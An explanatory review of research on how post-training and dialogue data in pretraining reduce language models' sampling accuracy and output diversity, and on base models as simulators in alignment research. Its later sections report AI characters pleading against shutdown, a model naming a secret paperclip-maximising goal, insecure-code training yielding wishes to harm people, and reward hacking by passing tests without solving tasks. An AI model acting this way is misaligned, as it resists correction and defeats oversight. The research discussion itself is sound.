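Random choices can have uneven odds. A survey simulator, for example, might need a model to answer "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o this kind of task in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked it 200 times for one draw from a 70–30 split, and it gave the more likely answer every time, even though it could write out the distribution almost exactly. Across five tasks, its average distance from the target was 0.52 for single draws and 0.03 for descriptions.

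Base models were better at single draws, but not reliable. The table gives the average distance from the target for five distributions:

| Model | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The Llama, Mistral and Qwen base models did worst on the two uneven distributions with five options, where their distances from the targets were 0.30 to 0.37. Llama's base model came closer to the targets when it wrote a list of 20 draws than when it made one draw at a time, so the gap between describing and sampling exists before post-training. OLMo 2, the only one of the four known to have trained on dialogue data, was slightly worse than the rest on this test, though its outputs were the most even in the number test.

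Lists can look random when they aren't. GPT-4o's lists had the right proportions but nearly the same order every time, so the model was reproducing a fixed pattern. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier benchmark for collecting all its samples from a single response, because that method cannot show whether a model can make independent draws.

Jang and colleagues also looked for the stage of training that makes random choice worse. In OLMo 2, the average distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after preference optimisation and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. By contrast, Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued from the Qwen2.5 base model with trillions of tokens that the researchers describe as non-instruction data, scored 0.168, slightly better than Qwen2.5's 0.203. This comparison of two base models suggests that extra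 pretraining does not itself harm random choice. Repeating the extra pretraining with dialogue data mixed in would test the effect of that data.

The researchers then added only part of the change that SFT made to OLMo 2's weights. A quarter of the change left the distance at 0.234, while the full change raised it to 0.317. This may suggest that a small amount of dialogue data would do little harm, but scaling down a weight change is not the same as training on less data. In Qwen2.5, where the change came from all of post-training, a quarter of it raised the distance from 0.198 to 0.248.

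Outside randomness helps post-trained models produce random outputs. Gu and colleagues found that when a prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters could convert it into a random digit or a draw from a bell curve accurately enough to pass statistical tests. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to accept or reject proposed coin flips instead of making their own. This reduced the average error of the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B from about 20 percentage points to 6 across 101 target probabilities and four wordings.

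### Training the ability back

Reinforcement learning usually narrows a model's answers, but it can also make them more random if the reward favours the right mixture. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B's chat version on prompts that each stated a distribution. For each prompt, they drew 64 answers and gave answer i the reward:

Aᵢ = 2 · [q(xᵢ) − p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ)]

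Here q(xᵢ) is the target probability of that answer, and p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) is its frequency among the other 63 answers. Suppose the target is 70% heads and the model produces 60 heads and 4 tails. Each head then gets a reward of about −0.47 and each tail about +0.50, so training makes tails more likely. If all 64 answers got the same score for their overall mixture, the model would learn nothing, because this training method compares each reward with the group's average.

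Reinforcement learning reduced the error from 0.589 to 0.376 on types of distribution that the model had not trained on. These figures exclude the error expected from a perfect sampler. MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 58.4% to 58.3%. Supervised training on the correct probabilities reduced the error almost as much, to 0.406, but MMLU accuracy fell to 48.2% and the score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 51.2% to 28.1%. Reinforcement learning did lower MMLU accuracy by 2.1 points when Arabi and colleagues trained on opinion surveys and draws from an urn.

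Supervised training can work with less damage. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) developed Calibration Fine-Tuning and tested it on 12 post-trained models. In one version, they trained the model on the correct probability of every possible next token. In the other, they trained it with ordinary next-token loss on many answers drawn from the target distribution. Both versions typically cut the sampling error to between a quarter and a half of the original, including on types of distribution left out of training.

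The training also changed answers to requests that named no distribution, such as one for a random city. In 100 answers to such prompts, Qwen3 14B initially gave about 11 different ones, compared with 36 after training on sampled answers and 49 after training on full probabilities. Variety increased in eight of the 12 models but fell in the smallest Qwen3 model and both Llama models. The clearest harm was a substantial drop in scores on school maths problems. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short, direct answers may have made the models less likely to reason at length.

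Unlike a typical instruction dataset, the sampled set has many answers to each request, in the right proportions. Pretraining uses the same loss, so dialogue data built this way might make a base model's choices more random.

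## What does this mean for people who use base models for varied samples?

Base models trained on some dialogue data still produce more varied outputs than the assistants made from them, so they remain useful to anyone who needs many different samples. But some of that variety comes from bad outputs, and how much a narrower model matters depends on the use. A survey researcher needs the right spread of answers, while a programmer looking for a bug fix needs only one that works. Most of the results below compare base models with post-trained ones, or post-trained models with people. They show how narrowing makes models less useful, but not how much dialogue data in pretraining narrows a base model.

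### Simulated respondents and users

Narrowing is most directly harmful when researchers use a model in place of a group of people, because they want to measure the spread of answers. Suppose 60% of people support a policy, but 90% of a narrowed model's samples support it. Drawing more samples would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 60%. The variance of the answers also falls from 0.24 to 0.09, so differences between groups will look more certain than they should.

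This can go badly with post-trained models. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them descriptions of 1,144 fictional people, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. The models answered a 44-question personality test as each person, rated 131 moral dilemmas and wrote self-introductions. The researchers also had personality test answers from 2,058 real Americans.

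They treated each person's 44 answers as a point in space and compared the two clouds of points in three ways. Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close their real neighbours are. The Hopkins statistic measures clustering:

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

Here u is the distance from a random location to the nearest simulated person, and w is the distance from a simulated person to the nearest other one. H is about 0.5 when the points are evenly scattered and closer to 1 when they form tight clumps. Complexity estimates the number of independent ways in which similar people differ.

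| Population | Coverage | Clustering (H) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B, tuned for role-play | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her, built for role-play | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse. CoSER-Llama gave the middle answer to 83.7% of the personality questions, yet it used the widest range of answers on the moral dilemmas, so results on one task are a poor guide to another. MiniMax's simulated people were varied and evenly spread, but almost none resembled a real person. Increasing the number of simulated people from 50 to 1,100 barely improved coverage or complexity. In self-introductions, the models mentioned gender 89% of the time but social class only 23%.

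Each description set the personality traits at low, neutral or high. Qwen3 32B respected these levels well but exaggerated the differences between them. Its "high" and "low" people differed by 13.7 standard deviations on average, and Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists call a difference of 2 huge. That threshold is too strict for groups defined by the trait itself, since the top and bottom thirds of a bell curve are about 4 standard deviations apart, but Qwen3's gap is more than three times even that.

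The fictional people were not matched to the Americans, which could explain some of the low coverage. However, when Qwen3 32B received profiles of the same 2,058 Americans, its answers still fell into separate clumps. The study excluded base models because they do not reliably follow instructions to play someone, so it cannot show whether post-training caused the collapse. Further fine-tuning on role-play lowered coverage, from 0.47 for Llama's chat version to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama, and from 0.64 to 0.56 in a similar experiment with Qwen3 32B. Adding role-play conversations to a base model's training might therefore fail to widen its range of personas, although these experiments began with chat models.

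Kang and colleagues, who found that base models continue real conversations more like people do, point out that a short list of traits fits many individuals, so two runs with the same list can produce conflicting details without either being wrong. To keep a simulated person consistent, they recommend adding any new detail to the base model's prompt before the next question, or starting with a long life story. They also suggest asking what the simulated person has just done instead of what they will do, because people describe their past actions more accurately than they predict their future ones.

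### Letting a chat model choose from a base model's attempts

Kang and colleagues' remedy for base-model turns that do not fit the conversation is a tandem model, which works as follows:

1. The base model reads the conversation as plain text and writes several candidates for the person's next turn.
2. A post-trained model reads the same conversation and judges how well each candidate fits.
3. The post-trained model picks one candidate and copies it exactly. It may not rewrite anything.

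In one version, the post-trained model first plans what the person believes, wants and intends to do. In the other, it checks the candidates in order and takes the first that meets every item on a checklist.

The table shows results with Mistral Small 24B as the base model and the post-trained Qwen3 14B as the selector. Variety is the Vendi score for up to eight turns, and similarity to people is the MAUVE score. The post-trained columns show results for Mistral's own chat version.

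| Conversations | Variety: base | Variety: tandem | Variety: post-trained | Similarity: base | Similarity: tandem | Similarity: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| WildChat | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Bookings | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Trip planning | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

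The tandem model's turns were less varied than the base model's in all five collections, so Kang and colleagues' conclusion that tandem models have the best overall accuracy and diversity does not hold for diversity. On WildChat, the tandem model's turns were also less varied than the chat model's. They were still far more like real users' messages than the chat model's were.

The clearest gain was on bookings, where similarity to people rose from 0.67 to 0.87. The researchers also labelled each turn in these conversations by its purpose, such as requesting something or giving information, and compared sequences of three turns with those in the real conversations. The distance from the human pattern was 0.33 for the base model, 0.35 for its chat version and 0.28 for the tandem. But when Qwen3 14B's base version wrote the candidates for the same selector, similarity on bookings fell from 0.71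 to 0.40, so the benefit depends on the pair of models.

Choosing among a base model's candidates naturally reduces variety somewhat. Suppose 20% of the candidates are polite thanks, and the selector always picks one when there is one. With eight candidates, it will choose thanks 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Taking the first acceptable candidate should reduce variety less, because acceptable turns keep roughly the proportions they had in the base model.

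A tandem model also cannot recover a kind of speaker that the base model no longer produces. If dialogue data cut a speaker's share of candidates from 5% to 0.5%, the chance of seeing that speaker among eight candidates would fall from 34% to 4%.

### Poems and stories

How much narrowing hurts creative writing depends on whether the writer wants an unusual piece or a polished one. West and Potts asked people to compare four-line poems from the Llama 3.1 70B base model, Meta's chat model and the full Tülu 3 model. Each model wrote five poems on each of four topics, and people compared them separately on originality, pleasantness and overall preference.

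| Contests won, out of four | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's chat model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

One of the base model's coffee poems is about adenosine and neurotransmitters, while the sample poems from both chat models are about aroma and morning. Readers' preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Although the base model had one preference win, its poems were generally unpopular, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15.

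The test was small, with each poem appearing in about eight comparisons per contest. Ten of the 15 poems in each contest also came from chat models whose styles are similar, which would make the base model's poems stand out as original.

The results for stories are more one-sided. Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare stories from the Olmo 3 7B base model with stories from its reasoning and chat versions. Each of these versions won more than 97% of its comparisons, even though post-training had reduced diversity. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept nearly all of its variety in stories, but won only about half of their comparisons with it.

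The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, may have exaggerated the difference, because it is a chat model and may favour writing like its own. Some evidence suggests that automatic judges are least reliable on matters of taste. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers to open-ended requests, and model judges matched those ratings less well when the raters disagreed. But such a preference seems unlikely to explain a 97% win rate on its own.

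### Counting only the good outputs

Random characters would score very well on most measures of diversity. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only outputs that meet a standard:

effective diversity = distinct valid outputs / all outputs

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, and 8 of them work and do 7 different things. Its score is 7/32, or 0.22. If a post-trained model also writes 32 programs, and 30 of them work and do 12 different things, its score is 12/32, or 0.38. The post-trained model produces far more duplicates, but it still gives the user more distinct working programs.

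Shypula and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and their post-trained versions. They used 108 programming tasks that describe an input and leave open what the program should do with it. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input and returned something, and two programs as the same if they always gave the same outputs. For stories, GPT-4.1 mini scored both quality and similarity.

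Models trained with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning scored below base models on diversity alone, but above them when the measure included quality. On the programming tasks, they were 2.29 standard deviations below the base models in embedding distance but 1.29 above in effective diversity, which includes quality. For stories, they were 4.58 standard deviations below when the judge considered only similarity, but 1.53 above when quality was included.

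The advantage in programming came from making fewer errors. Among working programs, models trained with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning generally produced more duplicates than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). These comparisons used a pairwise version of the measure, which counts a working program and a broken one as different, so failures still added to the scores.

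Raw diversity is therefore a poor guide to which model to use, even when choosing between two base models. Effective diversity is also a limited guide, because the result depends on the number of samples and on who filters them. Generating thousands of samples can work for programs, because software can quickly discard the broken ones, but an editor cannot read thousands of bad stories to find ten original ones.

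### Synthetic training data

People who generate training data can often filter it automatically, so a varied but unreliable model may suit them. In the programming example, the base model would write about 32 working programs in 128 attempts, and 28 of them would be distinct if new ideas kept coming at the same rate. A user who could generate four times as many samples would then get more distinct programs from the base model than the 12 the post-trained model produced in 32 attempts. In practice, the base model's total would be lower than 28 because new ideas become rarer as the number of samples grows.

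Shypula and colleagues found a similar trade-off with model size. Larger models produced more distinct working programs per sample, but smaller models, down to about 500 million parameters, produced more relative to their size. The test used only 32 samples per task, and with more samples, small models might run out of new programs sooner than larger ones.

Narrowing does more harm in synthetic data than in most other uses, because the next model is trained on the result. Using several chat models may add less variety than expected. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average was still 0.71 to 0.82. The 25 models' metaphors about time fell into two main groups, one about a river and the other about a weaver.

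A base model might add more variety to such a mix than another chat model would, though Jiang and colleagues did not test this. The benefit would be smaller if the base model had been trained on many chat-model answers. A developer who used its output to train another base model could then pass on the answers that chat models give most often.

### Many attempts at one problem

When software can check an answer, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

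pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers measure the chance that at least one of a model's attempts solves a problem, averaged over all problems. A model that scores lower with one attempt can score higher with many if it has some chance of solving more of the problems. Suppose a base model solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, while a model trained with reinforcement learning solves the first half 90% of the time and never solves the others. With one attempt, the base model scores 26% and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model scores more than 99%, and the trained model cannot score above 50%.

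Published results suggest that something like this can happen. Yue and colleagues (2025), cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that base models outperformed models trained with reinforcement learning when each model had many attempts at a problem. Karouzos and colleagues stopped their own tests at 16 attempts, too few to check that finding. Every version of Olmo 3 they tested solved 94% to 97% of the school maths problems in GSM8K at least once in 16 attempts, so no model could score much higher than the others.

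On a single attempt, the base model scored 56% and the reasoning model 93%. The base model's advantage is therefore useful only to someone who can make many attempts and recognise a right answer.

Without a way to check answers, people often take the most common one. Voting this way over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by about 24 points, to roughly 80%, but raised the reasoning model's by only 0.4 points. The base model gained more because its wrong answers varied, but it was still much less accurate than a single attempt by the reasoning model. The benefit of variety was clearer between two versions of Olmo 3 that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one with more varied correct answers gained 15 points from voting, while the other gained 7. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often a popular misconception.

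Dialogue data in pretraining could make correct solutions harder or easier to find by repeated sampling. If it cut the chance of a rare solution from 2% to 0.2% per attempt, the chance of finding that solution in 256 attempts would fall from 99% to 40%. But the worked solutions in this data could make right answers more common, as the maths gains in Olmo 3's mid-training experiment suggest.

### Choosing a prompt, a checkpoint and a decoding method

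The best-supported advice is to write the prompt as the start of a document that would naturally contain the desired text. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found that base models given a writing prompt often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. Adding the first 20 tokens of a human-written story largely prevented this. Using a different opening for each sample also adds some variety.

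Wording that resembles a request is worth avoiding for the same reason. When Peeperkorn and colleagues gave five post-trained models the same story openings in a plain format and in a chat template, the template made the stories less varied in almost every comparison. In the metaphor experiments, an assistant's cheerful opening also made base models' answers more alike. It is only an inference that dialogue data causes the effect in base models, or that a natural document avoids it.

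A second precaution is to check whether a checkpoint has favourite answers before relying on it. This follows from the evidence, but no study has tested it as a procedure. A user could draw 100 samples for each of several real prompts, at the temperature they plan to use, and count how often the most common answer appears. If it appears 40 times, its true share is probably between 30% and 50%. Using real prompts matters because favourites can change with the prompt, as Qwen3 8B's number choices did. A checkpoint from before mid-training may have weaker favourites, but that is also untested.

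Raising the temperature is a less reliable fix. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the top one, and 81% of answer pairs from the same model still had a similarity above 0.7.

Users can also combine a base model with its post-trained version at every token. Peeperkorn and colleagues call their method conformative decoding. The software first applies nucleus sampling to the post-trained model, with a threshold of 95%, and then scores each remaining token using both models:

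score(x) = γ · log p_post(x) + (1 − γ) · log p_base(x)

With γ at 0.5, the two models have equal weight. Suppose the post-trained model gives "river" a probability of 0.90 and "thief" 0.08, while the base model gives them 0.30 and 0.20. Nucleus sampling alone would produce "river" 92% of the time, and conformative decoding lowers that to 80%. An image outside the post-trained model's top 95% of probability can't appear, even if the base model gives it a high probability.

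By automatic measures, this method modestly increased the variety of stories for four of the five pairs of models while keeping quality about the same. For Llama 3.1 8B, stories from the same prompt became no more varied, and their wording became less varied. The researchers compared the method only with ordinary nucleus sampling at a temperature of 1, so a slightly higher temperature might have worked as well. They also write that a higher γ increases diversity, but in their formula it gives the post-trained model more weight, so anyone who changes γ should check its effect first.

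Tandem models and conformative decoding suit different problems. A tandem model keeps the base model's wording and can reject a whole turn that makes no sense. Conformative decoding keeps the chat model's ability to follow instructions, but it can only choose among words that are already likely under the chat model. Each has worked with some pairs of models but not others, so a user should try both on a sample of the real task and count the good, distinct outputs.

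## What does this mean for alignment research that treats base models as simulators?

Alignment researchers use base models to see what a model is like before anyone trains it as an assistant. Dialogue data in pretraining makes the results harder to interpret, because researchers can no longer assume that a base model's portrayal of AI comes only from human writing. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version still shows what post-training changed, and context can still bring out many kinds of character. Some think the dialogue data makes base models less useful as scientific instruments. Others want to add examples of a well-behaved assistant to pretraining on purpose, because they expect this to make the finished chat model safer.

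### A simulator and its characters

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, early alignment researchers mostly imagined agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders or oracles that answer questions. In *Simulators*, published almost three months before ChatGPT came out, janus (2022) argued that a model such as GPT-3 is none of these.

janus compares the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a rock, a rescuer and a murderer, and they don't share anyone's aims. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text can write characters with opposite goals in one scene, and they disappear when the scene changes. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

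The essay's central claim, the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. Training also gives the model no incentive to keep a character alive or to control its own prompt, because the model never writes its own input during training. According to janus, this makes the model partly corrigible, where a corrigible model is one that would not resist correction or shutdown. The argument assumes that training produces a model that only predicts.

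Dialogue data doesn't contradict the simulator thesis, which is about which characters a model can simulate, not how often each one appears. An assistant is one more character, and a model trained on other models' chats still doesn't write its own training data. Over several generations, though, models do influence what later models train on. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives an example in which many people learn a good explanation of a formula from ChatGPT and repeat it in papers and blogs, which the next model trains on.

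### Where the assistant's character comes from

Developers built the first chat assistants by having base models predict a character that hardly existed in the training data. nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that this left the character badly underspecified. Describing the assistant as helpful and harmless doesn't settle what it enjoys or how it feels about being replaced, so the model has to infer the rest from other text about AI. For later models, that text includes chatbots' answers that have spread online. nostalgebraist worries that published predictions of AI turning against people also shape the character.

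*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses a similar idea to predict the effects of training. In this account, pretraining teaches a model many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects one, the Assistant, and refines it. Training on an example answer should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

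This would explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes say in unrelated conversations that they want to harm people. Someone who slips flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts ask for insecure code, the wider harm does not appear, because writing the code is then just following instructions.

The character can also change without any dialogue data. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers. A base model trained without any chats could therefore still have learned a good deal from articles about how assistants behave.

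Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. Post-training might also create goals that belong to no character, and they think this could become more likely as developers scale up post-training.

### Which inferences need a base model without assistant text?

Dialogue data in pretraining doesn't invalidate a before-and-after comparison if the researcher only wants to measure the effect of post-training. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose the assistant's task. Heads meant a probability puzzle about dice, which the assistant likes, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. The chat model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the chat model generally favoured the outcome the assistant would prefer, while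 its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. The two models share their pretraining, so post-training must have produced the difference, whatever data the base model was trained on.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version gives the wrong total effect of assistant training when a researcher wrongly assumes the base model has had none. Suppose a model would show some behaviour 5% of the time without any assistant text, 30% after dialogue data in pretraining and 80% after post-training. The comparison correctly attributes 50 percentage points to post-training, but assistant-related training as a whole added 75. Similarly, finding the Assistant Axis in a base model shows that it existed before post-training, but not that human writing alone produced it.

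Reading a base model's view of AI as a summary of human opinion is riskier. If the model writes a scene in which an AI denies having feelings, the denial might come from novels and philosophy, or from answers that a company trained its chatbot to give. Marks and colleagues expect that if developers left an assistant's emotional language alone in post-training, the assistant would probably imitate the emotions common in pretraining text, especially those expressed by earlier assistants.

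The influence may also depend on when developers collected the text. In an informal comparison, nostalgebraist's *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* found older chat models' answers more generic and templated than recent models'. A base model could therefore learn a rather different assistant from a 2023 web crawl than from a 2026 one.

Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal, so pretraining is the likely source. But the pretraining data could include chatbots' retellings of the example as well as people's own writing,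 so the result is weak evidence about the effect of human writing alone.

Dialogue data should interfere least with steering a base model by context alone, at least for most prompts. In the earlier mixture example, dialogue data had a weight of 91% in a request-like context but only 1% in a neutral one. A prompt that opens as a court judgment should therefore still get the model to simulate a judge. But alignment researchers often want to simulate AI systems, and prompts for those characters are among the most likely to resemble dialogue data. A base model could therefore simulate forum users very well and still be a poor guide to how an AI would behave if it had learned only from people.

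### A character that asks not to be switched off

Suppose a researcher gives a base model a conversation log in which an engineer tells an AI system that she will switch it off at midnight, and the model continues the log with the system begging her not to. On the simulator view, the wish to stay on belongs to the character, not the model. That doesn't explain why the model produced this character.

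Fiction is an obvious source, since many stories about AI have machines like HAL 9000 that resist being shut down. Ordinary human writing could be enough on its own, because most people don't want to die and a human-like character wouldn't either.

A base model might also learn the wish to avoid shutdown from chatbot transcripts. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became famous in 2023 for erratic and emotional conversations that users posted online. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, janus imagines later base models role-playing Sydney whenever they act as chatbots. Mid-training data could contain the wish too, for example in role-play, although much of it might show assistants calmly accepting shutdown.

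Several sources can contribute at once, and their shares change with the prompt. Suppose AI characters plead for their lives in 50% of such scenes in fiction, 10% in chatbot transcripts and 1% in mid-training dialogues. If the log resembles a story, the model might give these sources weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The character would then plead in about 33% of samples, and 91% of those pleas would come from fiction. If the log resembles an ordinary chat, the weights might be 10%, 30% and 60%. The character would then plead in only about 9% of samples, and 58% of those pleas would come from fiction. In this example, dialogue data makes pleas rarer, and a researcher who tested only the chat format would underestimate how often they appear in other formats.

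Comparing models from different times could narrow down the cause. The table shows what to expect if a single source were responsible:

| Source of the wish | Base model from before ChatGPT | Recent model before mid-training | The same model after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction and other human writing | Present | Present | Little change |
| Chatbot transcripts on the web | Absent or rare | Present | Little change |
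| Mid-training data | Absent or rare | Absent or rare | Appears |

Real results would be harder to interpret. An older model might be too weak to follow the scene, and some behaviours vary between neighbouring checkpoints even when the data stays the same. Mid-training could also make a model better at staying in character, so that its characters more often express a wish it had learned from novels. To show that the wish came from the mid-training data, researchers would have to find passages there that express it and train a copy of the model without them.

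The remedy depends on the cause. A developer can edit its own mid-training data fairly easily and filter some chatbot text from the web. It cannot remove the fear of death from human writing, but it can add training text in which AI characters accept being switched off.

### Can a chat model stand in for a base model?

Researchers without access to a suitable base model sometimes prompt a chat model to behave like one. gwern objects that the assistant may only be imitating a base model. Much of a base model's value lies in its rare continuations, and gwern expects an imitation to look convincing in typical samples but be weakest in the rare ones. The mode collapse would have moved to a higher level, with the chat model adopting a "pseudo-base" persona that follows a narrow idea of what base models write.

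gwern suggests several checks. A researcher could ask for surnames or random numbers and look for a chat model's usual favourites. They could compare its token probabilities on ordinary text with those of a real base model, or add random web pages to the prompt and see whether the output becomes more varied.

Tests by Marks and colleagues support part of this concern, although they removed the chat formatting instead of asking the model to act. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a bare request for a poem about cats, it continued the text as if it were part of a code file, as a base model might. But in the coin-flip test, the assistant's preferences showed up in text that was supposed to come from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time it received the opening of a document on making anthrax, even without chat formatting. A few harmless samples would not have revealed either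 difference from a base model.

The measurements on Olmo 3 also support this, since preference optimisation lowered the model's entropy outside the assistant's turns too. A base model trained on some dialogue data is therefore a better research tool than a chat model imitating a base model. For studying how text other than instruction data shapes a model's AI characters, a checkpoint from before developers deliberately added instructions, such as Arcee AI's TrueBase, is better still.

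### The case for a good assistant in pretraining

Marks and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from the influence of pretraining. They argue that if post-training selects from existing characters, developers should make sure good ones are available. They report that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips. They therefore suggest writing stories and descriptions of AIs that behave admirably, then adding them to pretraining or to a separate mid-training stage, as Anthropic has done.

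Marks and colleagues' argument is strongest for traits that human characters rarely have. An AI might ideally be comfortable with being turned off or modified, unsure about its own nature and able to cooperate with many copies of itself. A model is unlikely to learn such a character from novels. As evidence that text added to pretraining can shape the assistant, they cite Tice and colleagues (2026). That study found that the finished assistant behaved worse when pretraining included more descriptions of harmful AI behaviour, and better when it included more descriptions of good behaviour.

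In the shutdown example, this would mean adding AI characters who calmly accept being switched off. The base model would then be worse evidence of what human writing implies about AI, but the assistant made from it might be safer.

### Would post-training swamp the difference?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, doubts that the pretraining mix matters this much. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, he imagines a model with only two personas, one good and one bad. He says text about misaligned AI might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, but post-training applies vastly more pressure.

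If post-training supplies enough evidence for the good persona, the writing's effect can hardly matter. Suppose the two personas start out equally likely and the writing makes the bad one four times as likely as the good one, a shift of two bits. If post-training then supplies 20 bits of evidence for the good persona, the good persona ends up about 260,000 times as likely as the bad one, compared with about a million times without the writing.

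That result depends on the personas behaving differently during post-training. If the bad persona behaves well whenever it is in training, the examples fit both personas equally, and the bad one remains four times as likely however long post-training lasts. Pretraining could therefore matter most for personas that behave alike during post-training.

In the same discussion, Vivek Hebbar suspected that real training doesn't follow the evidence as neatly as the two-persona example implies, and thought Hubinger's objection should at most halve the worry. Jan Kulveit suggested that heavy pressure might entrench something unwanted, such as a persona that lives under constant surveillance and has become skilled at doublethink.

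janus partly agreed with Hubinger. If a method of alignment fails because a model has read certain ideas, janus argued, it was too fragile anyway. But in janus's view, text from earlier language models influences new ones more than any particular discussion of risk does, and post-training can redirect that influence more easily than erase it. Penalising every mention of Sydney, for example, might teach a model to hide what it knows. janus would rather train the model to acknowledge Sydney and explain how it differs.

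Sam Marks, later first author of *The Persona Selection Model*, raised a problem with relying on a good persona from pretraining. Developers will probably reward some bad behaviour by accident, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the task, and this training would push against the persona. He expected post-training to provide most of the assurance that a model is safe.

### An assistant persona from the first token

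*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the pretraining mix matters by varying its assistant-related text while keeping post-training the same. The researchers started with 500 billion tokens of the data used for Olmo 3. A classifier picked out the harmful documents, and the researchers added an equal amount of harmless text, bringing the selection to about 10% of all documents. A Qwen model then wrote a first-person reflection for each selected document, based on a written constitution. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training mix.

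Each reflection followed the same marker that later opened the assistant's turns in chat, though the reflections are not dialogue data. One version of the model trained on them throughout pretraining, a second only in the final stage, and a third in both. Of the two control versions, one trained on the ordinary documents and the other trained without the harmful ones. All five then went through SFT on 300,000 conversations written to match the persona.

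The researchers tested the finished chat models on dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug used fabricated results. It can report the fraud or hide it so that patients keep the drug, and hiding it counts as the risky choice. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the one that had seen reflections throughout pretraining made risky choices 19 percentage points less often than the one that saw them only at the end, and 18 points less often than the ordinary control.

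The timing of the reflections affected the choices in the dilemmas, but late reflections worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

These results count against a strong form of Hubinger's objection, since identical post-training did not erase the differences. The early-trained models kept their lead in the dilemmas when safety examples made up between 0% and 60% of the post-training data. Minder and colleagues also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model trained on reflections from the start still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate on average, so it had retained something from pretraining.

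But whether the persona made a difference depended on post-training. When the researchers used the same prompts with ordinary answers, the advantage in the dilemmas disappeared. They call the missing connection persona binding, meaning that post-training has to attach the assistant to the character that pretraining supplied. They used only SFT, so it is unknown whether the connection would survive the extensive reinforcement learning that developers now apply. Hubinger could therefore still be right about frontier models.

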